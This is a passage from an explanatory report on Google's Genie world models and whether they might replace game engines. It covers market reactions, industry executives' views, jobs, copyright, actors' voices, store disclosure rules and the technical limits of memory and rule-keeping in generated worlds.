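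The timing also weakens the case that the falls were a response to technical progress. Google had announced Genie 3, the model behind the app, almost six months earlier. Investors sold when a more limited version, with shorter sessions and no text edits, became available to paying subscribers and videos of it spread online.

General nervousness about AI also contributed. Sherwood News connects the falls to a wider pattern of new AI products setting off selling in the industries they were aimed at, from business software to trucking. High memory prices were already hurting companies that make gaming hardware. Video Games Chronicle reports that Dylan Becker of the investment bank William Blair called the fears about games "overblown". Robert Coolbrith of Evercore ISI thought the market was largely ignoring creativity and people's desire to play where their friends play. Andrew Green, who runs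 Storygrounds, said in PocketGamer.biz's *Google's Project Genie sparks fall in gaming shares* that the reaction "tells you everything about how little Wall Street understands games".

Unity's shares were slow to recover. They were still at $26.71 on 11 June, according to FinancialContent's *Unity Software Inc. Common Stock (NYSE:U) Stock Quote*. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Unity (U) Stock Price, News & Analysis* lists them at $51.43 on about 10 November, well above the price before Project Genie.

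This recovery in Unity's share price doesn't show that engines are safe from replacement. Unity also runs an advertising network, and Moadel (2026), in *Unity Jumps 13% on First GAAP Profit Since IPO*, credits the network's AI system, Vector, with the company's growth. Vector grew 126% in a year, and Unity's total revenue grew 32%. Investors could have bought the shares for the advertising business without having an opinion about world models.

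### Little reaction to Genie 4

No comparable fall in share prices seems to have followed the announcement of Genie 4 on 27 October, though the model was better than the one behind the January falls. Roblox shares did drop in after-hours trading on 29 October, but *Roblox grows revenues in Q3 by 16%* (Takahashi, 2026) reports the drop alongside the company's quarterly results, which came out that afternoon. Unity rose 13% to $47.86 on 5 November, so it had closed at about $42 the day before, more than a week after investors learned of Genie 4. That was still higher than its price in January before the sell-off.

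Investors also had other news to consider. Take-Two had scheduled *Grand Theft Auto VI* for 19 November, the day Google opened Genie 4 to developers. On 7 October, Google and Unity (2026) announced a joint gaming platform for release later that year. *Google Playground and Unity Spark* (Takahashi, 2026) describes it as an easy way for creators to generate 3D games. Unity's shares rose 4% on the day of the announcement, Roblox's fell 4% and Take-Two's barely moved, according to *Unity Climbs 4% as Google Partnership Opens Game Creation to Non-Coders* (Moadel, 2026).

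The partnership is some evidence that Google does not expect its world model to make game engines obsolete soon. If it did, it would have less reason to partner with an engine maker on a gaming platform three weeks before releasing the model's next version. But Google is large enough to back both approaches, and the partnership is little evidence of what it expects in ten years.

Share prices reacted less to the more capable model in October than to the earlier one. This doesn't refute the replacement view, since investors may already have priced in better world models or may have paid little attention to the launch. Either way, share prices are a poor guide to what the models can do.

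### What the buyers and researchers want

Large companies are also spending heavily on world models. According to 虎嗅网, the chipmaker AMD announced in September 2026 that it would buy World Labs, founded by the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, for about $8.2 billion. The same article cites a *Wall Street Journal* report from October that Amazon was in talks to buy Decart, one of the two companies behind Oasis, for about $7 billion. The electric car maker Rivian bought a smaller company, Third Dimension.

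These sums show that serious buyers expect world models to be valuable, but their stated purposes have little to do with replacing game engines. 虎嗅网 describes AMD's aim as physical AI, or AI for robots and other machines that act in the real world. Rivian wants to use simulation to develop self-driving technology. Even if Amazon pays Decart's price, that would not by itself mean it is investing in games, since Amazon has many other uses for video that responds to its user.

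Genie's researchers have similar priorities. heise online reports that they think mainly of robotics and disaster simulation, although many people would think first of games. Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses the same underlying model to simulate rare road situations, such as a tornado or an elephant. Parker-Holder sees the greatest potential in a later stage of robotics, when robots can reliably grasp objects and walk on any surface but still have to deal with people who behave unpredictably. A world model could give them practice.

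This work will help games in some ways, because robots and players both need objects to stay where they were and to fall when dropped. But their needs also differ. A self-driving car gets more varied training if a simulated pedestrian steps into the road at a different moment in each run, while a player who has spent an hour learning when a guard turns around needs the guard to turn at the same moment next time. Robotics teams also have little use for saved games or fair scores, so the money now going into world models could produce far better simulators that still lack many of a game engine's functions.

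## The view that engines will stay and world models will feed them

Most engine makers and publishers expect studios to keep building games in engines and to use world models as one more source of ideas and material. Their executives argued this mainly in February and March 2026, when investors and reporters asked them about Project Genie, and Unity's Chinese business argued it again in July. Those statements all came before Genie 4. Take-Two's chief executive spoke again in November, after Google announced it, but about AI in general.

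### What a game needs besides a scene

Gu Shenhua runs AI product development for Tuanjie, Unity's engine for the Chinese market. In a 28 July interview reported in *Unity张俊波：世界模型来了，但“一句话生成游戏”还不现实* (刘, 2026), Gu said that 3D generators and future world models mostly produce assets, or a virtual world that people can experience but developers can't control well enough. A game also needs rules of play, a system of numbers, and logic for how things interact. Its makers also have to keep changing and running it for a long time.

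Suppose a studio wants to add a crossbow to an online combat game. Genie 4 could show a convincing crossbow in a generated scene, but the studio also has to decide how much damage a bolt does and how long reloading takes. If players with crossbows then win 70% of their fights, a designer can lower the damage from 40 to 32 for every crossbow at once, an adjustment developers call balancing. The studio might also reserve the crossbow for players who have reached level 12, which requires the game to store each player's level between sessions. With Genie 4, the designer has no damage figure to lower and no player level to check.

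In multiplayer games, the players' screens also have to show the same result when two players fire at each other. Many online games therefore keep the official game state on a server, which determines whether a shot hit, while each player's device draws its own view. David Baszucki, the chief executive of Roblox, told investors on 5 February that his company was adding this "server authority" to its platform because competitive games need it, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Roblox Q4 and Full Year 2025 Financial Results Transcript* (2026). He also wants the same game to run on a cheap phone with 2 gigabytes of memory and to look better on a PC or console. A world model would have to generate a separate picture for each player and keep those pictures consistent about who was hit.

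Publishers care about the years after release because they earn much of their money then. At Take-Two, recurring purchases such as virtual currency and add-on content made up 76% of net bookings, a measure of sales, in the last quarter of 2025, according to The Motley Fool's *Take-Two (TTWO) Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). A recent update to *Grand Theft Auto Online* let players own mansions. Players who buy one expect to find it in the same place next month, and a system with a rolling window can't guarantee that.

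### The engine as coordinator

Unity's chief executive, Matthew Bromberg, responded to Project Genie on an earnings call on 11 February. He expected world models to give creators inspiration and assets, and called them "complementary, not duplicative", Sherwood News reports. According to MarketBeat, he saw Unity's role as making AI output structured and deterministic. For example, a developer might get the idea for a door from a world model, then build the working door in Unity.

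On the same call, Bromberg also promised an upgraded Unity AI that would let people create complete casual games using only ordinary language. Unlike a world model, Unity's tool works inside the engine, so a developer should still have a project to open and edit afterwards.

Zhang Junbo, chief executive of Unity China, was more sceptical about prompts, telling Liu in July that he didn't much believe in generating a game from one sentence. He accepted that AI would transform production lines that now depend on dozens of kinds of specialist, but he expected the engine to become the place where developers coordinate AI models, assets, code and release.

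Unity China had just launched a version of Tuanjie built around this idea. Its Codely agent connects to AI models from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, so developers can make most of their assets without leaving the engine. The company also changed the engine's data format to make it easier for AI to work with.

Gu described AI companies as suppliers that add to the stock of assets, which the engine turns into a product. His example was 影眸, a Chinese company that generates 3D models. A developer can open a 3D model in an engine, but a Project Genie session leaves the developer with only a video. The "inspiration" half of Bromberg's description is therefore more accurate for Genie than the other half.

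Zhang expected small teams to get their chance, though each would still need someone who understands code and someone who understands art. He also expected games to become easier to make but no more likely to succeed. If a game that once took three months can reach the shops in three weeks, the first result may be a glut of similar games, and attracting players will cost more.

### Take-Two and Roblox

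Take-Two runs its own engines, and on 3 February the analyst Andrew Marok asked its executives how tools like Genie compare with them. Karl Slatoff, the company's president, replied that the two were "not even in the same ballpark". He said Genie was early in its development and looked to him more like interactive video. He called world creation a very small part of making a game and said he did not think AI could capture other parts, such as the storyline, emotional connection and the structure of missions. He said that if the tool worked out, it would make that small part better and more efficient. In a note upgrading Take-Two's shares, Marok similarly described world models as an additional tool for creating content.

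Strauss Zelnick, Take-Two's chief executive, has mostly argued that new tools don't guarantee hits. In February he called Project Genie "an opportunity, not a problem" and said that tools don't become entertainment by themselves, according to The Game Business' *Google’s Project Genie AI is a great sign of things to come*. In March he pointed out that existing technology already lets people release thousands of games a year, yet nearly all the hits come from large companies. Video Games Chronicle's *Take-Two CEO says it’s ‘laughable’ to say AI like Google Project Genie* also reports that he drew a comparison with AI music, saying that a prompt can produce a professional-sounding song but challenging anyone to listen to it more than once.

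He still held this view on 10 November, two weeks after Google announced Genie 4. GamesRadar+'s *GTA 6 CEO says AI will make creating games easier* reports that he said new technology had made assets easier to create but that making hits was still up to people. Jordan Gerblick, who wrote the article, thought his answer contained remarkably little for its length.

Zelnick may well be right about hits, but that doesn't show that studios will keep using engines. Hits could remain just as rare if every studio switched to generated worlds. His argument is a better response to investors who feared Take-Two would lose customers to amateurs than to someone who expects the company to drop its engines.

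Baszucki said on the February call that Roblox, which already runs its own game platform, was also developing a world model that creators could use to walk around and "paint" possible worlds. mobilegamer.biz's *Roblox hypes AI content generation and older player potential after strong financials* quotes him wondering where video ends and interactivity begins. Roblox captures about 30,000 years of human interaction every day and trains AI models on it. If those records include what players did as well as what they saw, they would contain information that ordinary internet video lacks. According to MarketBeat, Baszucki also stressed how hard it is to synchronize a 3D world in the cloud, which Roblox's existing platform already does.

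### Humble and Dicken on new tools

Rod Humble and Luke Dicken debated how quickly studios should adopt AI at GamesBeat Next, an industry conference in San Francisco. Humble, chief executive of Megastructure, has been making games since 1990, and Dicken is a former head of AI at Take-Two. Feld (2026) reported on 9 November, in *Rod Humble and Luke Dicken size up AI’s real impact*, that they agreed on more than they had expected.

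Dicken and Humble both treated AI as an everyday tool and thought originality had to come from people. Dicken said AI helps a team to be "less bad", for example by catching gaps in a design document, but leaves new ideas to humans. Humble said AI tools drift towards the average without human direction, so developers should use them in subversive ways. He was much more enthusiastic than Dicken, and called this the best time he had ever seen to be a game developer.

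They disagreed about how fast to adopt AI tools. In Humble's workflow, AI agents write the features, many other agents test them, and an automated system publishes each new version. He wants people not to touch the code at all. But the software that coordinates the agents took him six months to build, and he advised other developers not to attempt it. Dicken thought studios were wasting money by chasing every new tool. He expects the industry to settle on a common set within three to five years, and advised studios to "shut up and ship" in the meantime. The moderator, Tadhg Kelly, mentioned a team that had left so much playtesting to agents that nobody on it had looked at the game.

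Humble's agents write and test code, so a game's rules take less work to produce. This may help engines more than it threatens them. If a small team can get a working lock, inventory and save system from an agent in an afternoon, it has less reason to want a world model that lacks them. Dicken's timetable also suggests that a studio gains little by reorganizing its production around Genie 4 now, because Google may change the tool several times before the industry settles on an approach.

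### What the speakers stand to gain

Nearly everyone who makes the complement argument has a financial interest in it. Unity sells an engine, and Bromberg spoke less than two weeks after its shares fell. Executives use earnings calls partly to reassure shareholders, so an engine maker was unlikely to say on one that engines were finished. In October, a few weeks before Genie 4, Unity's chief executive warned that asking an AI to reproduce an existing game doesn't make anyone Hideo Kojima, the designer of *Metal Gear Solid*. GamesRadar+ noted in the headline of *Asking the AI to reproduce a game that has already been made* that he was launching an AI that people could use to do that.

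Take-Two has a different interest because it makes its money from games. Cheaper worlds would cut its costs, and it could survive the end of engines. It needs hits to stay rare and *Grand Theft Auto* to remain one of them, and Zelnick predicts both.

These interests matter more for the forecasts than for Unity's and Take-Two's descriptions of what Genie lacks, because Google itself acknowledges the main weaknesses. Bromberg's statement that world models will not "in any way" replace engines has no time limit and rests largely on his own judgement. The companies' actions are somewhat better evidence. Roblox is paying for a world model while it keeps improving its engine, and Unity has partnered with Google, so both are at least acting as if the two technologies will coexist.

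### The reply that engine makers are describing today's models

People who expect world models to replace engines can answer that these executives were describing a product that is now out of date. Slatoff and Bromberg spoke in February, before Project Genie had sound, text edits or a planner. An industry figure quoted in 刘's article of 28 October called the pace of progress unbelievable, because two years earlier AI couldn't draw hands correctly in a still picture.

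The reply effectively counters part of Slatoff's list. He said AI could not capture storyline or mission structure, but Gemini can now plan a short sequence of events and revise the plan when the user interferes. This is far from a good mission, but it makes such a categorical claim seem unwise.

Improvement in world models is a weaker reply to Gu, because better pictures and longer sessions would not give a designer a damage figure to lower or settle which of two players fired first. Only stored rules would do that, whether they came from an engine or from code added to Google's hybrid world model. In an October article, written after the launch of Genie 4, 刘 repeats the Unity China argument and finds that Google's list of limitations still supports it.

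The reply also has some backing from inside the industry. Tim Sweeney, chief executive of Unreal's maker Epic Games, has as much reason as Bromberg to defend engines. Yet he expects AI to make developers up to ten times as productive and to produce entirely new genres, Takahashi (2026) reports in *Epic Games CEO Tim Sweeney predicts AI revolution in gaming*. Sweeney warned on 13 November that studios that refuse to adopt AI may be unable to compete. A former boss behind *Grand Theft Auto IV* likewise told Collins (2026), in *My firm is more interested in what AI can do*, that his firm cares most about how AI could change play. Collins was not fully convinced, and thinks AI in games still lacks an equivalent of *Toy Story*, the film that proved computer animation could carry a whole feature.

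If they are right, AI will bring more to games than cheaper scenery. But a new genre could still run on an engine, and Sweeney presumably hopes it will run on Epic's Unreal Engine.

### Grand Theft Auto VI

*Grand Theft Auto VI* came out on 19 November. In its launch week it drew 31.4% of the attention to games that the research firm Screen Engine/ASI measured, nearly three times the record *Fortnite* set in 2019. The firm tracks more than 8,500 games on Google, YouTube and Twitch (Smith, 2026, *GTA VI’s launch causes 26% drop in live-service game attention*). The combined share of live-service games, which receive regular updates, fell from 57% to 42.4% in a week.

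Rockstar Games, a Take-Two studio, worked on GTA VI for more than a decade. The main story takes about 60 hours to play. Rob Nelson, who helps run Rockstar North, described layers of systems that control how characters behave, how the police respond to crimes and how the world reacts to a player's choices. *Rockstar's Rob Nelson explains how GTAVI became a living world* (Takahashi, 2026) gives the example of a traffic jam. A player stuck at a red light may pull around the waiting cars and hit one, and its driver may curse or give chase.

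The launch shows that enormous numbers of people are interested in a world that a large team built over many years. Few people think players have lost interest in such worlds, and the launch is strong evidence against that view. The figures are much weaker evidence of how studios will make other games.

Searches, videos and streams measure attention, however, and people had many reasons to pay attention to Grand Theft Auto VI. The previous game in the series came out in 2013 and has sold more than 225 million copies. Screen Engine/ASI's own head of gaming, Colan Neese, called the new game a "one-of-one". Analysts put the spending behind it at $1.5 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The CEO behind Grand Theft Auto VI doesn’t play video games*). Hardly any other studio could spend that much, and those that can't may find generated scenery more attractive after seeing what they have to compete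 with.

Players also had no generated game of similar ambition to choose instead, so the success of *Grand Theft Auto VI* can't show that they would reject a generated world that worked equally well. Players notice if a street changes when they turn around, but most never see how a studio made it.

Only three other games have reached first place in the firm's weekly ranking since 2019: *Minecraft*, *Roblox* and *Fortnite*. *Minecraft* creates its landscapes with an algorithm, and *Roblox* relies on its users to build things. So players have given the top spot to worlds that no professional artist laid out by hand. But all four games store what players do in them, so a house in *Minecraft* is still there when the player who built it returns.

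## Objections from developers and players over jobs, copyright and quality

Many objections to AI-generated worlds have nothing to do with how well the technology works, so even a perfectly consistent world would draw them. Artists worry about their jobs, publishers about their characters and actors about their voices, and some players don't want to buy anything an AI made.

Few developers or unions seem to have commented on Genie 4 itself. The early reactions that 刘 collected include an internet user's joke that game studios were all in a long meeting that day. Most of the serious statements are about generative AI in general (systems that produce text, pictures, sound or code on request), so applying them to Genie 4 takes some interpretation.

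### The industry survey

The best figures on what game workers think come from the annual industry survey by the Game Developers Conference (GDC). *2026 State of the Game Industry*, published in January 2026, is based on responses from more than 2,300 people, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. Of these, 36% use generative AI in their jobs, and 52% said its effect on the industry was negative, while 30% called it mixed and 7% positive.

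Opinions differ by profession. Among visual and technical artists, 64% called the effect negative, as did 63% of designers and writers and 59% of programmers. Executives and people in business operations were more favourable, but only 19% of them called it positive. Use follows a similar pattern, at 30% in game studios and 58% in publishing, support and marketing companies, so the most likely users are often people whose work the tools don't imitate.

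The negative share was 18% in 2024 and 30% in 2025. GDC redesigned the survey this year to reach more marketers, investors and support staff, and warns that reliable comparisons between years won't be possible until 2027. The rise is probably still real, because business staff tend to like AI more than artists do, and adding more of them should, if anything, have lowered the negative share.

The survey is also a poor guide to opinion in China and Japan, two of the most important countries for games, because only 1% of respondents live in each. More than half live in the United States. The survey came out before the public could try any Genie model, and GDC asked about chatbots, code assistants, and image and video generators. Among respondents who use AI, 81% use it for research or brainstorming, and 35% (about one in eight of everyone surveyed) use it for prototyping. Only 5% use it in features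 that players see.

GDC also asked what guides people's decisions about AI and received more than 1,600 written answers. In about 30% of them, respondents rejected AI tools for any purpose, mostly because of the source of the training data, energy use and the risk to jobs. The 30% is a rough figure because GDC used an AI tool to sort the answers.

### Jobs

Tools meant to save work are arriving at a bad time for game workers. In the GDC survey, 28% of respondents had lost a job in the past two years, and half said their current or most recent employer had made layoffs in the past 12 months.

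However, only 6% of people affected by layoffs said the company had cited automation or AI, while 43% said it had cited restructuring. This is decent evidence that AI had not caused most of the layoffs by the end of 2025. But the figures cover only the reasons employers gave, and a company that cuts its art team because it expects AI to do the work can also call that restructuring.

On 16 November, three days before Google opened Genie 4 to developers, a group of European unions published a manifesto against generative AI in games. IWGB Game Workers' *On Generative AI Usage in the Games Industry* (2026) argues that AI is replacing workers directly and indirectly, and that the remaining work is duller because people spend their time supervising the software and fixing its mistakes. The unions are most worried about junior jobs. Employers tend to give AI the tasks that beginners used to learn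 on, and if the industry stops hiring beginners, it will eventually run short of experienced people.

The manifesto covers early concept art and reference material as well as the finished game. This matters for Genie 4 because concept artists can lose paid work when a studio generates its prototypes, even if, as the tool's defenders can argue, the studio discards those prototypes and players never see the generated images.

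The unions also reject the idea that workers are free to ignore AI. An employer can make AI optional and then set deadlines that workers can meet only by using it. Only 6% of GDC's respondents said their company requires AI tools, but that figure doesn't capture pressure from deadlines. One artist in Ukraine told GDC, "AI is theft. I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired."

The best reply comes from very small teams. A solo developer in Germany wrote to GDC that using AI is fair for anything too large for one person and a few freelancers, because not making the game would be worse. Two friends who use Genie 4 to try out a drowned city haven't taken work from a concept artist, because they couldn't have afforded one. This reply is much weaker for a publisher with an art department.

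Cheap prototypes might protect some jobs by leading teams to drop ideas early, before the studio hires a large team to build them. Among people affected by layoffs, 32% said their employer had cited a cancelled project as a reason. Nobody has shown that Genie 4 has this effect.

Carcasole's *We’re Not at All in a Stage* quotes Google answering these objections by playing down Project Genie as a way to make a whole game. That was a fair description of the product, but it won't reassure anyone who expects it to improve.

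The union at Wizards of the Coast, which makes *Magic: The Gathering* and *Dungeons & Dragons*, wants the company to stop promoting generative AI and adopt a binding policy on its use, according to Gamereactor's *Wizards Union Expands as Workers Push Back on Generative AI* (2026). The union began with the team behind the online version of *Magic* and expanded in October. A contract can stop a manager from forcing an artist to use Genie 4, but it is harder to write one that makes a studio hire a junior artist it thinks it no longer needs.

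### What Genie learned from

Many artists object to generative AI because companies trained it on other people's work without asking. Google has published little about Genie's training data. Diego Rivas told The Verge in January that Google had trained Genie 3 "primarily on publicly available data from the web" (*Google's AI helped me make bad Nintendo knockoffs*). Footage can be publicly available without its owner having agreed to let an AI company use it.

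Nintendo Life's *Google's 'Project Genie' Is Basically A Massive Plagiarism Tool* (2026) goes further and states that Google used YouTube videos, mostly without permission. Rivas's statement doesn't mention YouTube. In The Verge's test, the reporter Jay Peters generated an imitation of Nintendo's *The Legend of Zelda: Breath of the Wild*. When its hero, Link, jumped, he opened a paraglider, as he does in the real game. Peters suspected that the model had learned this from the many videos of people playing the game. That seems likely, but it doesn't show whether Google had a licence to use them.

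Google's best legal defence in the United States would be fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Courts consider, among other things, what the copy is for and whether it harms the market for the original. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies that had trained language models on books. One found that Anthropic's training was fair use but that its library of pirated copies was not. The other ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had presented too little evidence of market harm, but wrote that such training would often be illegal.

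Neither case involved games. Game developers could argue that a model competes with their games if it turns footage of them into places people can walk around. That argument may be easier to make than the claim that a chatbot competes with a novel. Developers can also think the practice is unfair even if a court allows it.

### Worlds that resemble existing games

Peters also made imitations of *Super Mario 64* and *Metroid Prime*. They weren't good games, as they had no score and nothing to do except walk and jump, but anyone who knew the originals would recognize them.

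Project Genie did block some requests, including a prompt based on *Kingdom Hearts*, a series that features Disney characters. When Peters described the characters instead of naming them, the app produced a preview picture with close likenesses of Donald Duck, Goofy and several others, but stopped him when he tried to enter the world. Shortly before his article came out, it also stopped generating worlds based on *Super Mario 64*, citing the "interests of third-party content providers". Asked why the Nintendo worlds had worked, Rivas said Project Genie was an experimental prototype designed to follow users' prompts, and that Google was monitoring it and listening to feedback.

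ScreenHub's *Google's Project Genie AI game creation tool is already sparking copyright takedowns* reports that rights holders were having some clips removed. It also says users could generate whatever they wanted, but Peters saw some prompts blocked, so the filters existed but were inconsistent.

No court had ruled on the imitations, so Kotaku's conclusion that they were illegal was too certain. US copyright protects distinctive characters such as Link, though, and a studio would be taking a serious risk if it published a game with a copy of him.

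The *Kingdom Hearts* preview points to a less obvious risk, that a designer could recreate an existing character without knowing it. Peters knew which characters he was describing, but a designer who asks for a spiky-haired boy with a key-shaped sword may not. Genie 4's watermark doesn't show whose character a picture resembles. Google can reply that human artists also produce lookalikes by accident and that filters improve. Peters tested Genie 3, so his results don't establish how Genie 4 handles the same prompts.

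Small developers have less protection than Nintendo. 404 Media describes how people used generative AI to clone a game idea that the developer Holmér had shared online, adding to the knockoffs already sold on phone and console stores. Copyright covers a game's art, code and characters but not the idea behind it, so a developer whose idea is copied may have no legal remedy. Genie 4 probably adds little to this problem for now, because a cloner needs something to sell, and an AI that writes code is far more useful for that than a two-minute Genie session.

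### Who owns a world made from prompts

A studio might also be unable to stop others from copying its generated world. US copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in March 2025. In a report that January, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't give users of current AI tools enough control over the output to count as its authors, even if the prompts are long or revised many times. One reason it gave was that the same prompt can produce different results.

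People can still hold copyright in what they contribute themselves, such as a drawing that remains recognizable in the output, changes they make to the output afterwards, or a creative selection or arrangement of generated pieces. The Copyright Office decides such claims case by case.

If a studio's artist had painted the opening picture for the scene with the saxophonist on the lake, the studio would own the painting and could probably claim the parts that stayed visible, such as the platform and the twisted tree. It would have a much weaker claim to the far shore, which Genie 4 generated when the camera turned, or to a whale that somebody added by typing five words, so a competitor might be free to use both.

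This would be a serious problem for a game made entirely of generated scenes, but it hardly matters for a prototype. If the studio likes the far shore and has an artist model it for the finished game, copyright protects the artist's own creative work as usual. It also still protects the code, script and characters that people wrote, even if the game contains some generated material.

### Characters that speak without actors

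Actors were already fighting over computer-generated voices before Genie 4's characters began to talk. SAG-AFTRA, the American union for screen and voice actors, went on strike against major game companies in July 2024, mainly over AI. Its members approved a new Interactive Media Agreement a year later.

Under that agreement, a company needs a performer's informed consent before it makes a digital replica, which is a computer-generated copy of the performer's voice or likeness. Performers can also suspend their consent during a strike, so the company can't use their replicas to produce new material during that time.

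These terms give good protection to an actor whose voice a company wants to copy, but much less to one who loses a part to a voice that resembles nobody's. If Genie 4 makes up a voice for a castle guard, there may be no identifiable performer to ask or pay. The agreement also binds only the companies that sign it.

In May 2025, Epic Games let *Fortnite* players hold live conversations with an AI version of Darth Vader that used the voice of James Earl Jones, who had died the year before. Although Jones's family had agreed, SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the US labour board against an Epic subsidiary. The union argued that the company should have bargained with it first, because other actors had previously voiced Vader in games.

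One reply is that temporary voices in prototypes rarely take work from anyone, since developers often record placeholder lines themselves or use a computer voice until the script is final. Recordings also can't replace dialogue that reacts to unplanned events, but a studio could still license a performer's voice and pay for its use in live conversations, if its tools allowed that. Google describes Genie 4 as inventing voices from a prompt, which suggests a cheaper option that actors fear.

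### What Steam requires developers to disclose

Players who want to avoid AI-made content need to know which games contain it. Since January 2024, Steam, the largest store for PC games, has required developers to disclose their use of generative AI. Valve, which runs Steam, shows much of this information on a game's store page.

Valve distinguishes between content that developers generate with AI in advance and content that AI generates while the game is running. For live content, the developer also has to explain what prevents the game from producing anything illegal. Valve asks about AI-generated material that players see or hear, such as art, sound, writing and translation, including on the store page. In January 2026, it clarified that it isn't concerned with AI tools that only make development more efficient.

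A team that explored an idea in Genie 4 and then built the game by hand would therefore probably have nothing to disclose. A game that streamed Genie 4's output to players would count as live generation, and its developer would have to explain safeguards for a model that only Google controls. Valve also relies on developers to be honest, since it can't easily tell how a studio made a texture.

Tim Sweeney of Epic, which runs a rival store, argued in November 2025 that such labels make no sense because nearly all future games will involve AI. He may be right about the future, but a label that distinguishes a generated voice from a spell-checker would still be useful to players who care about actors. *Video Game Union Manifesto Calls On Consumers* (Parker, 2026) reports that the European unions urge people to support games made without generative AI and to be vocal about disliking it. The unions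 insist that AI in games "is not inevitable" (quoted in Kerr, 2026, *GenAI does not create, it appropriates*).

### How players and award bodies have reacted

*Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, a role-playing game by the French studio Sandfall Interactive, was one of the most admired games of 2025. In December, the Indie Game Awards named it game of the year and best debut, then withdrew both prizes within days. The awards' rules banned generative AI, and Sandfall had told the organizers it used none, but the game was released with a few AI-generated placeholder textures, which the studio replaced soon afterwards.

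The case shows that temporary material can end up in a finished game by mistake, which is a risk for anyone who uses Genie 4 for early work. But the jury's decision is weak evidence that players minded the textures, which most of them never noticed. The jury punished Sandfall for breaking an awards rule and for making a statement that turned out to be false. The same game had won the top prize at the much larger Game Awards that month, and it sold millions of copies.

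*Arc Raiders*, a shooter released in October 2025, is a better test because players could hear the AI. Its developer, Embark Studios, used AI to generate speech from recordings of actors it had paid. Eurogamer's reviewer gave the game two stars out of five, largely because of the generated speech. The game had still sold more than 12 million copies by January 2026.

*Arc Raiders* shows that a good game can succeed despite AI-generated voices, at least when the voices are a small part of it. People may have bought it for its human-made levels, weapons and rules, and put up with the voices. Its sales are much weaker evidence of how well a game would sell if AI generated everything on screen.

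Fear of players' reactions also affects what studios admit. One game designer in California told GDC that they tell nobody how they use AI because of the likely backlash. If many developers do the same, players have already bought and enjoyed games with more AI in them than they know, and will have more reason to be angry when they find out.

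## Whether a generated world can keep rules and remember events

Players accepted generated voices in *Arc Raiders*, but few would accept a game that lost track of what they had done. Every game needs a source of truth, a single authoritative record of what has happened. In an engine, that record is the game state. A world model on its own has only the video it has generated so far. The first technical disagreement between people who expect world models to replace engines and people who don't is over whether video can serve as that record.

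Memory consists of several abilities, though discussions of the subject often treat it as one. A model can have some of these abilities without the others.

### Four abilities and a test for each

The simplest ability is to show a place unchanged when the player returns to it. A tester can note the number of windows and the colour of each door in a row of houses, turn away for 30 seconds, then turn back and check that everything matches. The test can be repeated with longer absences until something changes. Google published evidence of this kind for Genie 3. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* describes pictures from the start of a session and from 20 and 40 seconds in, all with the same trees to the left of an ancient gate. That is a good result for a model with no stored 3D scene, but nothing had happened to the trees between pictures.

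Preserving a change to an object is harder. If the tester breaks one window, walks away and comes back, that window should still be broken and the others intact. The model has now generated the window both intact and broken, and has to reproduce the later version. Some things should also change while out of view. If the tester lit a candle before leaving, it should be shorter when they return.

A game also has to apply a rule every time. A tester can try a locked door 50 times without the key, from different angles, at a walk and at a run, and then once with the key. The door should open only on the last attempt, which is needed because a model that never opened any door would pass the first 50. 雷峰网 similarly recommends running Google's pipette scene twice from the same picture, aiming once at the right well and once to one side of it, to see whether the results differ.

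Small failure rates matter a lot when players trigger a rule often. If a rule holds 99% of the time and each player triggers it 100 times in an evening, about 63% of players will see it fail at least once.

The fourth ability is keeping track of numbers such as score, money or ammunition. If an enemy has 200 points of health and each hit removes 50, the enemy should die on the fourth hit, even if the player spends a few minutes in another room after the third. The tester should keep the enemy's health off the screen, because otherwise the model can copy the number from one frame to the next.

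Popular AI proposes checks like the first two for Genie 4 and recommends measuring failures across many runs, including those that look bad. A single good clip is weak evidence for any of the four abilities, especially the third.

### What falls outside the rolling window

An engine and a world model carry the past forward in different ways. In simplified form:

```
engine:       new state  = rules(old state, input)
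              picture    = draw(new state)

world model:  next frame ~ P(frame | last N frames, input)
```

A game engine's state can include something that happened 30 hours ago, but when a world model generates a frame from only the previous N frames, an older event can affect the result only if it left a visible trace that is still in those frames.

So a locked door may open for a player without the key, and an enemy wounded long ago may be as hard to kill as an unhurt one. Better training can't fix this, because the missing facts aren't in the model's input.

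A designer can get around the problem by keeping the information visible. A wounded enemy could limp, or a bar could show its health, as the bar at the bottom of the screen did for the model that imitated *DOOM*. The picture then stores the information, but unreliably, because the model redraws any number in every frame and a 3 can turn into an 8. Genie 4 already has trouble with text that isn't in the opening description.

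The model can also mishandle information that is still inside the window. Li, Meng and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Pixels to States* that a model of this kind learns the rules of a world only as correlations between pixels. The same blow may kill an enemy or only wound it, depending on a health value the model isn't given. A button press can also be ambiguous, because the same key can do different things at different moments in a fight.

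### Longer memory and stored views

A longer window would help, but the computation it requires grows quickly. Video models work on tokens, small units of compressed picture. *Matrix-Game 4.0* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that turns every four frames of 480p video into 405 tokens. At 24 frames per second, a minute of play would come to about 146,000 tokens, and a 40-hour game to about 350 million. In the standard design, the model also compares each new token with all the stored ones, so the computation per frame grows with the number of stored tokens.

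*Video Generation Models as World Models* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to make such models more efficient, describes this growing store as a central bottleneck. It adds that methods for speeding up generation, which mostly cut the number of steps needed for each frame, are usually not enough to make a world persist.

Developers therefore compress past frames. Some models keep recent frames in detail and compress frames more as they age, while others condense the whole history into a running summary. Both methods discard detail, so a small object in an old frame, such as a brass key, can easily be lost.

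Another remedy is to store past views and fetch only the useful ones. The system saves each frame with the camera's position and direction. When the player turns around, it finds the saved frames that overlap most with the new view and adds them to the model's input. This helps a good deal with the first ability. The houses look the same, however long ago the player saw them, because the model has a picture of them to work from.

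But the same method can make the second ability worse. Li, Meng and colleagues give the example of a player whose attack demolishes a building. If the player returns, the system may fetch a view from before the attack and show the building intact.

Newer systems try to store the current state of the world instead of its past. ActWorld keeps the frames in which an event changed an object. PERSIST maintains a compressed 3D version of the whole world and keeps it updated, including the parts out of view. Li, Meng and colleagues consider these methods effective in their own areas but doubt that they are ready for fast action games, where many small changes add up and the model has to correctly determine what to update at every step. Nobody has yet found a principled way to do this.

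### A language model that keeps notes

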